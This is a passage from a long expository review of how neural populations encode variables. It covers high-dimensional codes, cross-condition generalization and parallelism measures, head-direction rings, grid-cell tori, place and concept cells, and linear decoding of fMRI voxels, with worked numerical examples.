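For a stimulus that varies in d ways, the limit is 1 + 2/d, because there are more waves of each frequency. Natural images vary in very many ways, so their limit is barely above 1, and the observed spectrum is close to it. On this account, the mouse's visual cortex uses about as many dimensions as it can without becoming erratic. Stringer and colleagues tested the theory with simpler sets of stimuli and found steeper spectra, as predicted. The power law also remained when they removed the corresponding pattern from the images, so that pattern alone does not explain it.

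*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar exponent in macaque V1, but its 166 neurons were too few to settle the exact value. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* extends the idea to people. It contrasts this kind of code with the view of some earlier researchers that the visual system reduces images to fewer dimensions at each stage until only those useful for behaviour remain. Using functional MRI and 33 images, *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* found relatively low dimension in early visual areas and higher dimension in frontal and parietal ones, which also fits poorly with steady compression. However, 33 images could not reveal thousands of dimensions in any area, so the two studies' findings do not contradict each other.

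The number of reliable dimensions has not levelled off even in the largest recordings. Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and reported that this number kept growing with the number of neurons. Sixteen dimensions that tracked the animal's behaviour accounted for half of the variance, and the remaining dimensions had no immediate link to anything the mouse saw or did. A flattening participation ratio is compatible with this growth, because that measure gives little weight to the many small components. The function of these components is unknown. They may be unidentified signals, but their reliability rules out only noise confined to single cells.

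### Generalist neurons across the cortex

A high-dimensional code requires neurons that respond differently from one another. *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this diversity across the whole mouse cortex. The team analysed more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions, all from mice performing the same decision task, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. Earlier disagreements about this diversity had been hard to resolve because laboratories used different animals, areas and tasks.

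Clear groups of specialised cells appeared only in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, cells responded to varied mixtures of what the mouse saw, did and decided. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that these cells rarely duplicated one another. The researchers could still often tell from a cell's responses which region it came from, so regions differ on average even though the cells within each are diverse. In the abstract of a talk at CEA, a French research organisation, Posani and colleagues argue that this diversity produces high-dimensional activity and lets linear readouts separate the task's conditions.

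Not everyone accepts that specialised neurons are rare. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* covers the dispute. Posani's team replies that single-electrode recordings tend to miss quieter cells with broader responses. All the mice did the same task, and the team wants to know whether neurons look more specialised in other tasks.

### When every variable is decodable

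The most common evidence for a linear code is that a linear decoder can read out a variable, and this evidence is weaker when the code has more dimensions. In the prefrontal recordings of Rigotti and colleagues, a linear decoder could read out the kind of test, the first object and the second object. But there are 1,352,078 ways to split the 24 conditions into equal halves, and if the code is close to its maximum dimension, a linear decoder can read out nearly all of them, even though most mean nothing to the monkey.

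In a high-dimensional code, a decoder can classify held-out trials correctly even when the labels are arbitrary. If labels are assigned at random to individual trials, testing on held-out trials exposes a decoder that has only memorised them. But if one label is assigned at random to each *condition*, new trials of that condition keep the label, and the decoder succeeds on them. The neurons do distinguish the two groups of conditions, but they would have distinguished any two groups.

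A better test compares a decoder's accuracy for one variable with its accuracy for other splits of the conditions. In the code with seven equal dimensions, all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into two groups of four give the same 9.5 per cent error, so 90 per cent accuracy for colour is no evidence that the code represents colour better than other splits. In the cube, a decoder reads colour, shape and size far more accurately than most other splits. Reporting the accuracy for every split alongside that for the variable of interest distinguishes the two codes, although a task with only two or four conditions has few splits to compare.

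## How can a decoder trained in some situations work in new ones?

Experimenters who train a decoder on every condition cannot tell whether it would work in a new combination of circumstances. Animals meet such combinations all the time. For example, a person who knows ripe plums from a market stall can usually recognise one on a tree. Neuroscientists test for this kind of transfer by leaving whole conditions out of a decoder's training and then measuring its accuracy on them.

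### Two measures of transfer

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. In the earlier example with eight combinations of colour, shape and size, an experimenter can measure the CCGP for shape by fitting a linear decoder to trials from three of the four circle conditions and three of the four square conditions, then testing it on the remaining circle and square conditions. There are 16 ways to choose the pair to leave out, and the CCGP is the average accuracy over all of them.

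Bernardi and colleagues, who named the measure, call a variable "abstract" when its CCGP is clearly higher than a random arrangement of the conditions would give. Eight randomly scattered points sometimes line up, which can produce accuracy a little above 50 per cent by chance. To find the range expected by chance, they repeatedly moved each condition's average response to a random position, preserving the overall spread of the averages and much of the structure of the noise.

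The parallelism score measures the same property from angles, without fitting a decoder. The experimenter pairs each circle condition with a different square condition and subtracts the average responses, which gives four shifts in activity. The experimenter then averages the cosines of the angles between the shifts, over all six pairs of shifts. The score is the highest such average across the 24 ways to match the circles with the squares. It is 1 in the cube, where the four shifts for shape are identical, and 0 in the code with seven equal dimensions, where the shifts are all perpendicular.

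### When a direction transfers

Two variables are enough to work out what determines the angle between shifts. Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average response to each of the four stimuli is then

r = m + s·a + c·b + s·c·d,

where m is the average over all four, a is the effect of shape, b is the effect of colour, and d is the part that depends on the combination. These are all lists of N numbers, one for each neuron. If every neuron responds additively, d is zero.

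When the stimulus is red, c is 1, and changing a circle to a square shifts the activity by 2a + 2d. When it is blue, the shift is 2a − 2d. The colour effect b cancels in both cases. The dot product of the two shifts is 4(|a|² − |d|²). If a and d are perpendicular, each shift has length 2√(|a|² + |d|²), so dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cosine = (|a|² − |d|²) / (|a|² + |d|²).

When |d|² is a third of |a|², the cosine is 0.5. In the earlier example, with shifts of (20, 0) for red and (0, 20) for blue, a is (5, 5) and d is (5, −5). These vectors have the same length, so the cosine is 0.

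The error formula from Yang and colleagues becomes Φ(−2 × cosine) for a decoder trained on the red stimuli and tested on the blue ones, when the two blue averages are again four units of noise apart.

| Squared length of d, relative to a | Cosine | Error on the untrained colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 84% |

In the last row the decoder does worse than guessing, because the shift for blue stimuli points mostly the opposite way.

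The d term impairs transfer, but it also lets a linear decoder read the exclusive-or of colour and shape. A code can support both transfer and this readout if the signal is strong enough. Suppose a has length 4 and d has length 2, in units of the noise. The cosine is then 0.6, and a decoder trained on red stimuli misclassifies only about 0.4 per cent of blue ones. A second decoder can read the exclusive-or with an error of 2.3 per cent. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of distorted squares and cubes combine good transfer with many groupings that a linear decoder can read.

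A high cosine does not guarantee transfer, because the error formula holds only if the decoder's cut-off has been adjusted for the new colour. Suppose neuron 1 fires at 10 for a red circle, 20 for a red square, 30 for a blue circle and 40 for a blue square, while neuron 2 fires at 10 for red and 30 for blue. Changing the shape from circle to square raises neuron 1 by 10 in both colours, so the cosine is 1. A decoder fitted to all four stimuli can use r₁ − r₂ − 5 and classify them all correctly. But a decoder fitted only to the red stimuli will use r₁ − 15 and label both blue stimuli as squares. It fails because colour also shifts activity along the shape direction, so a and b are not perpendicular.

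Bernardi and colleagues point out two further ways in which a decoder can fail to transfer even when the shifts are parallel. The left-out conditions may lie much closer together than the ones used for training, and elongated noise can pull the fitted weights away from the line between the averages. The parallelism score doesn't reflect any of this because it uses only the directions between average responses. CCGP does, so it can change with the amount of noise even when the averages stay the same.

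### A hidden rule in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to two monkeys doing a task with a hidden variable. On each trial the monkey saw one of four pictures and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a drink for two of the pictures and only avoided a delay for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct response reversed for all four pictures, and the reward changed for two of them. Each set of rules is a context, and on the trials they analysed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied.

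The monkeys did worse than chance on the first picture after a switch because they were still following the old rules. They then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen since the switch. They could not have done this by relearning each picture separately, so they must have inferred the new rules for one picture from what happened with another.

The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area. Context, reward and action each had two values, which gave eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split eight conditions into equal halves. The first analysis covered 900 milliseconds of activity ending just before signals about the new picture could arrive, so it reflected the previous trial and the current context.

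An ordinary decoder, trained on every condition, could read most of the 35 splits in every area, but very few of them transferred to left-out conditions. Context and the previous trial's reward transferred in all three areas. The previous action transferred in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although the ordinary decoder could read it there.

These codes supported transfer and were also high-dimensional. Their shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy over the 35 splits, was between 70 and 75 per cent. To test whether a simpler code could explain this, the team simulated one with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and set the lengths of its sides to reproduce the measured CCGP for context, reward and action. In each area, all 100 simulated boxes gave a lower average accuracy than the recordings. Purely additive responses, which would form a box, therefore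 cannot account for the data, and the real arrangement is closer to a distorted box.

Once the picture appeared, the average accuracy over all splits rose to about 88 per cent, and reward and action for the current trial transferred in all three areas. Context did not transfer in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, even though an ordinary decoder read it there with about 90 per cent accuracy. Transfer of context was barely above chance in the anterior cingulate cortex and better in the hippocampus. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the frontal areas were combining context with the picture, since the correct response depends on both. In the formula above, this would increase d and reduce the cosine. They had too few neurons to test the idea in the brief interval when the decision is made.

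There is some evidence that the geometry matters for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by about 7 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points, but with about three times the uncertainty, and the drop was not statistically significant. The team treats this contrast as a sign that performance is related to the geometry, not just to the presence of information. But the drops were similar in size, so the evidence that transfer is worse on error trials is stronger than the evidence that ordinary decoding is unaffected.

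Each of the eight conditions was left out of the decoder's training in turn, but the monkeys knew all of them, having mastered the task before recording began. High CCGP means that a fixed linear readout could handle an unfamiliar combination, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that they use this as a proxy for an animal's ability to do so. They point out that a monkey could infer the rules without such a code, by memorising what follows each possible sequence of trials. The result also covers only three variables with two values each. A code that handles every combination of those three might still fail if something else changed, such as the room or the type of reward.

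### Learning, new layouts and other agents

Recordings from people help show when such a code forms. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), by Courellis and colleagues, describes neurosurgical patients who also had to infer hidden rules. Their hippocampal activity represented several task variables in a transferable format, but only after they had learned to make the inference. The format was similar whether they learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions. These results link the format to successful reasoning more closely than recordings from fully trained animals can, but they do not show that the format caused the success.

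Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure of problems*, changed the physical layout of a task while keeping its logic the same. Mice poked their noses into one port to start a trial and then chose between two others, one of which gave a reward more often. The better port changed from time to time, and after ten of these reversals the team moved the ports. As the mice met more layouts, they needed fewer trials to find the better port, which suggests that they carried over what they knew about the task's structure.

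The recordings covered 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 345 in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Each session used three layouts, and a port that started trials in one layout could be a choice port in another. Prefrontal neurons tended to respond to the same step of the trial wherever its port was. CA1 also represented the steps in every layout, but with different neurons in each, and some of its cells responded to a particular port instead. Some prefrontal cells were also tuned to particular ports, and some CA1 cells kept their role across layouts. A decoder trained to identify the step of the trial in one layout should therefore work better in another if it reads prefrontal activity rather than CA1 activity.

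This may differ from the monkey results, where a decoder for context transferred to new conditions in the hippocampus but not in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, because the two studies varied different things. The monkeys always looked at the same screen and used the same button, whereas the mice had to go to different places, and many hippocampal cells respond to an animal's location. A decoder can transfer across one kind of change and not another, so a variable's CCGP depends on which conditions the experimenter leaves out of training.

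A decoder may also need to work across different tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025), Tafazoli and colleagues trained monkeys to switch between three tasks that shared some components. The monkeys' neurons represented a given stimulus feature or movement in the same subspace (a set of directions in population space) in each task that used it. Activity in the relevant subspaces became stronger as the monkeys worked out which task they were doing. A brain organised this way could build a new task from components it can already read out.

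Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, asked whether the code for one's own position also works for someone else's. Twenty-one epilepsy patients with electrodes in the hippocampus used a joystick to chase fleeing prey in a video game. Of 726 neurons, about 30 per cent tracked the position of the player's marker, 26 per cent tracked the prey the player went on to catch, and 19 per cent tracked a second prey the player ignored. Many neurons tracked more than one.

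The team trained a linear decoder to tell whether the player's own marker was on the left or right of the screen. When applied to the position of the chosen prey, the decoder was correct 73 per cent of the time, even though the maps of the two positions mostly occupied different directions. The ten strongest components of the map for the player's own position captured 71 per cent of the variance in that map but only 12 per cent of the variance in the map for the chosen prey. Two maps can differ along most directions and still share the one that separates left from right.

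A linear transformation could also predict the prey maps from the player's own map, but this alone would not let a decoder trained on the player's position work for the prey. If neuron 1 tracks the player's position and neuron 2 tracks the prey's in the same way, one map is a rotated copy of the other. Even then, a decoder that relies on neuron 1 will perform at chance on the prey.

The decoder trained on the player's position was correct only 32 per cent of the time when tested on the ignored prey. Chericoni and colleagues describe this as generalisation with an inverted axis. A fixed readout would still choose the wrong side about two-thirds of the time. A circuit could correct the error by reversing the sign, but it would need a separate signal indicating which prey the activity referred to.

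In the patients whose eye movements the team could analyse, a decoder trained on gaze direction was correct 79 per cent of the time for the player's own position and 62 per cent for the chosen prey's. Players usually looked at their own marker or the prey they were chasing, so these positions are often correlated. Chericoni and colleagues used an encoding model designed to separate their effects, but any remaining correlation would make the decoder seem to transfer better than it does.

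### What makes directions line up

The recordings describe transferable codes without explaining how they arise. Yang and colleagues approach this problem by calculating how the cosine changes as an artificial network learns. Their simplest network is linear, which means that each unit's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs and the target outputs both depend on shape and colour, and each has its own version of a and d. Let νₓ be |d|²/|a|² for the inputs and ν_y the same ratio for the targets. With one hidden layer between input and output, the cosine for shape at the end of training is

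(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Suppose the inputs have a ratio of 1, which gives a cosine of 0, and the targets have a ratio of 0.25, which gives a cosine of 0.6. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.33 in the hidden layer. If the targets encode the shape and the colour separately, ν_y is zero and the hidden-layer cosine reaches 1, even for inputs whose shape directions are unrelated. This happens because each component of the representation grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. The combination part d is absent from such targets, so training does not amplify it.

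More layers give the targets more influence. With nine hidden layers, the same inputs and targets give a cosine of 0.55 in the last hidden layer. The cosine also rises from layer to layer within a network whenever the targets are better aligned than the inputs. During training, the cosine in a network that starts with very small weights can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value.

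These results depend on strong simplifications, including a final layer whose weights are always the best possible for the current representation. Small image networks trained on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres did not meet most of these assumptions but still showed the main effects, with better alignment in later layers and in deeper networks. The calculations also cover networks with a nonlinear step. When that step sets negative values to zero, as is common, alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. The two types of nonlinearity that Yang and colleagues analysed generally make a layer's output less aligned than the sums that went into it.

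They tested this last prediction on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, using 18 translation directions such as English to Spanish. For each direction they took 80 word pairs and compared the shifts from one language to the other. Removing the nonlinear step from the model's last block raised the average cosine between shifts from 0.207 to 0.242. It also raised the accuracy of a decoder trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent.

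The decoder can be this accurate even though the shifts have an average cosine of only about 0.2, probably because training on many pairs averages out what is peculiar to each. Suppose each shift is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part that is twice as long. Two such shifts have a cosine of about 0.2. The average of 40 of them has a cosine of about 0.95 with the common part, because the unrelated parts largely cancel. The same reasoning explains why Bernardi and colleagues expect CCGP to improve when the decoder trains on more conditions. A CCGP score therefore depends on how many conditions the experimenter leaves out as well as which ones.

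Yang and colleagues also predicted that alignment would increase along the ventral visual stream, as it does through the layers of their networks. They tested this on part of the IT and V4 recordings that Majaj and colleagues had made public, using boats, tables, fruits and animals. Tables and animals have legs, while fruits and animals are natural. They could therefore compare the shift from boats to tables with the shift from fruits to animals for legs, and the shift from boats to fruits with the shift from tables to animals for naturalness. With 88 recording sites from each area, the cosine between the paired shifts was about 0.68 higher in IT than in V4 for both properties.

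| Accuracy of a decoder on the pair of categories left out | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 37% | 60% |
| Natural or artificial | 39% | 66% |

The V4 decoders did worse than chance for both properties. In the two-variable formula, a negative cosine means that d is longer than a. If that is the cause here, V4 activity separates boats and animals from tables and fruits more strongly than it separates the categories by legs or by naturalness. This grouping has no obvious meaning and may reflect simple visual properties that these pictures happen to share. In IT the grouping no longer dominates, but the decoders' accuracy of 60 to 66 per cent on new categories is still far from reliable.

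The analysis covers four categories with eight objects each, and one of the two monkeys contributed only 18 of the 88 V4 sites. In that monkey, the difference between the areas was in the same direction but noisier. The increase in alignment from V4 to IT fits the learning theory, but it also fits the proposal that the ventral stream untangles object manifolds. Under that proposal, we would expect decoders to transfer better from IT than from V4 regardless of how the brain learns.

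## Which brain codes do not fit one direction per concept?

A single direction in population space suits a variable that has two ends, such as size, or only two values, such as the contexts in the monkeys' task. Heading has many values but no ends, because an animal that keeps turning eventually faces the way it started. Other variables could be coded along one direction, but the brain uses a separate group of cells for each value. These variables may still be linearly decodable, but the same change in the variable does not always shift activity in the same direction.

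### The head-direction ring

Head-direction cells work like a compass. Each cell fires most when the animal's head points in the cell's preferred direction. Suppose that their tuning follows a cosine, like that of the reach cells in motor cortex. With θ as the heading and θᵢ as the cell's preferred direction,

rate = b + k cos(θ − θᵢ) = b + (k cos θᵢ) cos θ + (k sin θᵢ) sin θ.

Each cell's rate is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the animal's heading, so a linear decoder can recover both. These two numbers are the heading's coordinates on a circle of radius 1. No weighted sum gives the angle itself, because a weighted sum changes smoothly and returns to its first value as the animal turns full circle, whereas the angle rises to 360 degrees and then drops to 0. Converting the two numbers into an angle takes a nonlinear step.

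| Starting heading | Position (cos θ, sin θ) | Shift after a left turn of 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 270° | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |

The same left turn produces a different shift from each starting heading. The shifts for turns starting at 0 and 90 degrees are perpendicular, and those for turns starting at 0 and 180 degrees are opposite, so "turn left" has no single coding direction. The straight path from 0 to 180 degrees also passes through (0, 0), where every cell fires at its baseline rate b and the pattern represents no heading. The heading halfway through the turn, 90 degrees, is off this path at (0, 1).

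Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, recorded head-direction cells in mice during waking and sleep. A later analysis of recordings from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, looked for a ring in the population activity without using the animals' measured headings. In all seven mice, activity in windows of about 100 milliseconds formed a ring, even though the animals moved freely and their behaviour varied in at least five ways.

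The researchers fitted a curve to the ring and used distance along it to estimate heading. Once they had set the starting point and direction around the ring, the estimate closely matched the measured heading, so equal turns cover roughly equal lengths of the ring. The estimate also predicted the cells' spikes better than the measured heading did, perhaps because the animal's internal sense of direction sometimes differs from its actual heading. The ring persisted in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the animal receives no directional cues, which suggests that connections within the circuit maintain it.

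*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports the same ring in waking and REM sleep, using a different analysis. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that in the postsubiculum, a cortical area that also contains head-direction cells, headings read from the ring alone gave the same tuning curves as real headings.

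### Grid cells and the torus

Each grid cell in the medial entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, fires at many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells belong to modules, and the patterns of cells in one module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The module's activity therefore repeats each time the animal moves by one full period of the pattern. The smallest repeating patch is a rhombus, and an animal that leaves it on one side enters an identical patch from the opposite side. Gluing the opposite sides of the rhombus together makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

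Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus in six modules from three rats, with 66 to 189 grid cells each. They placed a ball around every point in population space, enlarged the balls until they merged, and recorded which holes lasted longest. A torus should give one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules did while the rats foraged in an open box. In five of them, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than position in the box did.

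The torus remained when the rats ran on a wagon-wheel track, which distorted the hexagonal patterns of individual cells. Between the two environments, a cell's firing location on the torus moved by about 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees in shuffled data. Five of the six modules kept the torus in REM sleep, and four kept it in slow-wave sleep. The module that lost it in both kinds of sleep had only 72 cells in the analysis, which may have been too few.

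These results favour models in which connections among grid cells restrict the patterns they can produce together. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reports that neural oscillations play a key role in the torus's appearance, so the cells' spatial patterns may not fully explain it.

The torus also has a partly linear description. *Hexagons all the way down* models a grid cell as the sum of three waves that cross the floor in different directions. Each wave is a cosine of the animal's position along one direction, so it is a weighted sum of a cosine feature and a sine feature, as with heading. The three waves give six features, so a module's activity spans at most six dimensions, however many cells it has. Gardner and colleagues kept the first six principal components of their data because these explained a particularly large share of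 the variance in every module, which fits the model.

A linear decoder could read the six wave values from such a module, but no decoder, linear or not, could read the rat's position in a large room from it, because places one period apart evoke the same activity. The brain would need other modules with different spacing, or other cells, to tell those places apart.

### Place cells

A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Suppose a track has four places, and four cells each fire at 20 spikes per second in their own place and at 0 elsewhere. A linear decoder can read the position from their firing rates as (r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ + 4r₄)/20. If there is food at both ends of the track, r₁ + r₄ − 10 is positive at the food and negative elsewhere. A linear decoder can read any other grouping of the four places just as easily,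 because each place has its own weight.

As in the code with seven equal dimensions, this flexibility limits transfer. Moving from place 1 to place 2 shifts activity by (−20, 20, 0, 0), and moving from 3 to 4 shifts it by (0, 0, −20, 20). These shifts are perpendicular, so a decoder trained to tell 1 from 2 does not help tell 3 from 4. Real place fields overlap, which makes the shifts for neighbouring steps more alike, but the shifts for distant steps remain unrelated.

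In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) calculated how many principal components are needed to describe the activity of idealised populations in which every cell has the same bell-shaped tuning around a different preferred value. Position on a circular track is a single number, but if the standard deviation of each cell's tuning is 5 per cent of the track's length, their formula gives nine components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The number rises as the tuning narrows, and some place fields in rodents cover less than 1 per cent of a large environment.

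The number of principal components also grows exponentially with the number of encoded variables. De and Chaudhuri calculated more than 600,000 components for a population broadly tuned to eight variables. Principal component analysis would therefore greatly overstate how many variables such a population encodes, even with unlimited data.

### Basis functions

Cells that respond to combinations can help guide movements as well as match pictures. For example, when a person sees an object, the retina gives its position relative to the line of sight, but reaching for it requires its position relative to the body. With the head still, a first step is to add the position of the eyes in the head to the object's position on the retina.

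Suppose that both positions can be −1, 0 or 1. If every cell's rate depends additively on the two, a linear decoder can read their sum but cannot detect when the object is straight ahead of the head (a sum of 0), because a flat boundary cannot separate a middle value from the values on both sides. With nine cells, one for each combination, the decoder can detect this by adding the rates of three cells: those for (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1).

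In 1997 Alexandre Pouget and Terrence Sejnowski proposed that neurons in the parietal cortex, an area that helps guide movement, work on this principle. In their model, a cell's firing rate is a bell-shaped function of the object's position on the retina multiplied by an S-shaped function of eye position. Weighted sums of enough such cells' responses can approximate any smooth function of the two positions, so the responses are called basis functions. One set of weights on these cells could guide an eye movement, which needs the object's position relative to the line of sight, and another could help guide a reach.

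The number of cells and dimensions grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten preferred values for each variable, two variables need 100 cells and four need 10,000. De and Chaudhuri show that when tuning is a product of this kind, the number of components grows as the product of the numbers for the separate variables. In their simulations of cells that combined bell-shaped and S-shaped tuning, the mixture that Pouget and Sejnowski used, the number of components grew exponentially with the number of variables.

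### Cells for people and cells for regions of face space

Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, respond to one person or place. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described these concept cells in 2005 from recordings in patients with epilepsy. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

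A concept cell is an extreme case of one direction per concept, since the direction for a person is the axis of a single neuron. But if each person has a separate cell, the change in activity from a young man to an old man has nothing in common with the change from a young woman to an old woman, so the code has no direction for a shared attribute such as age.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, tested how selectively these neurons respond to particular people. Twelve neurosurgical patients viewed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of 1,577 sufficiently active neurons, 53 responded selectively to one person and 102 to several. A neuron that responded to only one of the 50 people may also respond to people outside that set.

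For 42 of the 102 human cells, the people whose faces the cell responded to looked alike, as measured by a network trained to recognise faces. Cao and colleagues describe these cells as tuned to a region of face space. Their firing falls when a face moves out of the region in any direction, so they resemble exemplar cells more than the axis cells of macaque face patches. The axis model explained only a small proportion of the human cells, no more than expected by chance.

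Timing suggests that region cells may be an intermediate step between facial features and knowledge of individuals. Region cells that responded to several lookalikes became active about 264 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Cells that grouped people by association, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, became active at 387 milliseconds, and cells that responded to one person at 438 milliseconds.

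The evidence for regions depends partly on the analysis. Cao and colleagues drew the regions on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but can distort larger distances. The map also changes with the set of pictures, but they replicated their results using distances in the network's full feature space. Twenty-six cells also responded more strongly to unfamiliar faces inside their regions than to faces outside them, though the difference was small.

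### Linear in which sense?

Whether these codes count as linear depends on which claim the word makes and which features describe the variable.

| Code | What a weighted sum can read | Additive encoding | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-direction ring with cosine tuning | cos θ and sin θ, but not the angle | Yes, in cos θ and sin θ | Not for a given turn |
| One module of grid cells, modelled as waves | Six wave values, but not position | Yes, in those six values | Not for a given step |
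| Place cells | Position and almost any other function of place | Only with a separate feature for each place | Not for a given step |
| Basis-function cells | Any smooth function of the variables | No | Generally not |
| Concept cells | Whether a particular person is present | Yes, with one feature for each person | For a person, but not for traits that people share |
| Region cells | Whether a face lies in a particular region | No | No |

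The table leaves out whether the brain's own circuits use a weighted sum, which recordings alone cannot settle.

### When does curvature show?

An experiment can miss a curve by sampling only a small part of it. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains that a neural manifold, the curve or surface on which population activity lies, can bend as a whole and still be nearly flat in any small part. On the head-direction ring, turns from 0 to 15 degrees and from 15 to 30 degrees shift population activity in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.97), so an experimenter who tested only these headings would see a nearly straight line. Turns from 0 to 90 degrees and from 90 to 180 degrees produce perpendicular shifts (cosine similarity 0).

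In motor recordings, the curvature of neural activity also depends on the task. *Nonlinear manifolds underlie neural population activity during behaviour* (Fortunato, 2022) reports that a curved manifold captured activity in monkeys' motor cortex better than a flat one, even in a simple reaching task. When a person attempted handwriting, activity in motor cortex was more curved for lines in 16 directions than for lines in one, and more curved for the whole alphabet than for a few similar letters. In mice that grasped and pulled an object, activity was more curved in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, than in motor cortex. A surface that can bend always fits data at least as closely as a flat one, so these differences between tasks and regions are more informative than the better fit alone.

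Fortunato also trained artificial networks on the reaching task and found that their activity became more curved as they gained recurrent connections. But the shape may differ between recordings. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* applied a nonlinear method to 95 sessions and found a saddle-like shape, judged by eye, in 52 of them, while 14 looked random. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* argues that motor cortex uses separate dimensions for different parts of a skill, rather than a single small manifold.

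The shape of a code can sometimes be found even in a narrow task. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the grid-cell torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. One likely reason is that a straight path wraps around the torus many times and, at most angles, gradually covers its surface.

The structure researchers find also depends on their method of analysis. The Transmitter's essay on dimensionality compares neural data to a printed page folded into a paper crane. Principal component analysis would reveal the crane's three-dimensional shape, but reading the page requires a nonlinear method that unfolds it. However, one comparison on hippocampal, motor and prefrontal recordings found that linear and nonlinear methods gave similar results in many circumstances.

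No analysis can detect curvature if the experiment gives each variable only two values, because two points always lie on a straight line. The transfer that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys therefore cannot show whether a third context would have fallen on the same line as the other two. With three values, an experimenter can check whether the response to the middle value lies on the line between the responses to the other two. On the head-direction ring, the response at 90 degrees lies off the line between the responses at 0 and 180 degrees, a full radius from the midpoint.

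## What can go wrong when brain scans are decoded?

Most of the recordings described so far used electrodes or microscopes to pick out individual neurons. Surgeons seldom have a medical reason to put electrodes into a person's brain, so most decoding in people relies on functional MRI. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks usually 2 or 3 millimetres wide, and takes a reading from each one every second or two. When neurons in a voxel become more active, blood flow there rises by more than the cells need. The fresh blood flushes out haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen, which strengthens the signal. Each reading therefore reflects the combined activity of many cells, with a lag of several seconds. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* puts about 40,000 neurons in a 3-by-3-millimetre voxel of V1.

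Researchers used to average scans over neighbouring voxels and over trials to find regions that respond more in one condition than in another. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out that this averaging hides the differences between particular stimuli, such as two remembered colours. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues looked at the pattern across voxels instead. They showed people faces, houses and several kinds of everyday objects, and compared the patterns in one half of the scans with those in the other half. A category's pattern in one half usually resembled the same category's pattern in the other half more than it resembled any other category's, even without the voxels that responded most strongly to that category. This approach is called multivoxel pattern analysis (MVPA), and most later studies use a linear decoder for it, with voxels instead of neurons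 as inputs.

### How weak voxels add up

*Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) applied linear decoding to the tilt of striped patterns, which the brain seemed to represent too finely for a scanner to detect. V1 neurons that prefer the same tilt are grouped in columns, which in monkeys are only 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide, so a 3-millimetre voxel should contain about equal numbers of neurons preferring each tilt. Four people viewed patterns at eight tilts, 22.5 degrees apart. For each tilt, Kamitani and Tong fitted a weighted sum of 400 voxels in V1 and V2, then predicted the tilt with the largest sum. On held-out trials, the root-mean-square error was between 18 and 31 degrees, compared with about 53 for guessing. When they scanned two of the people again 31 and 40 days later, the original weights worked almost as well.

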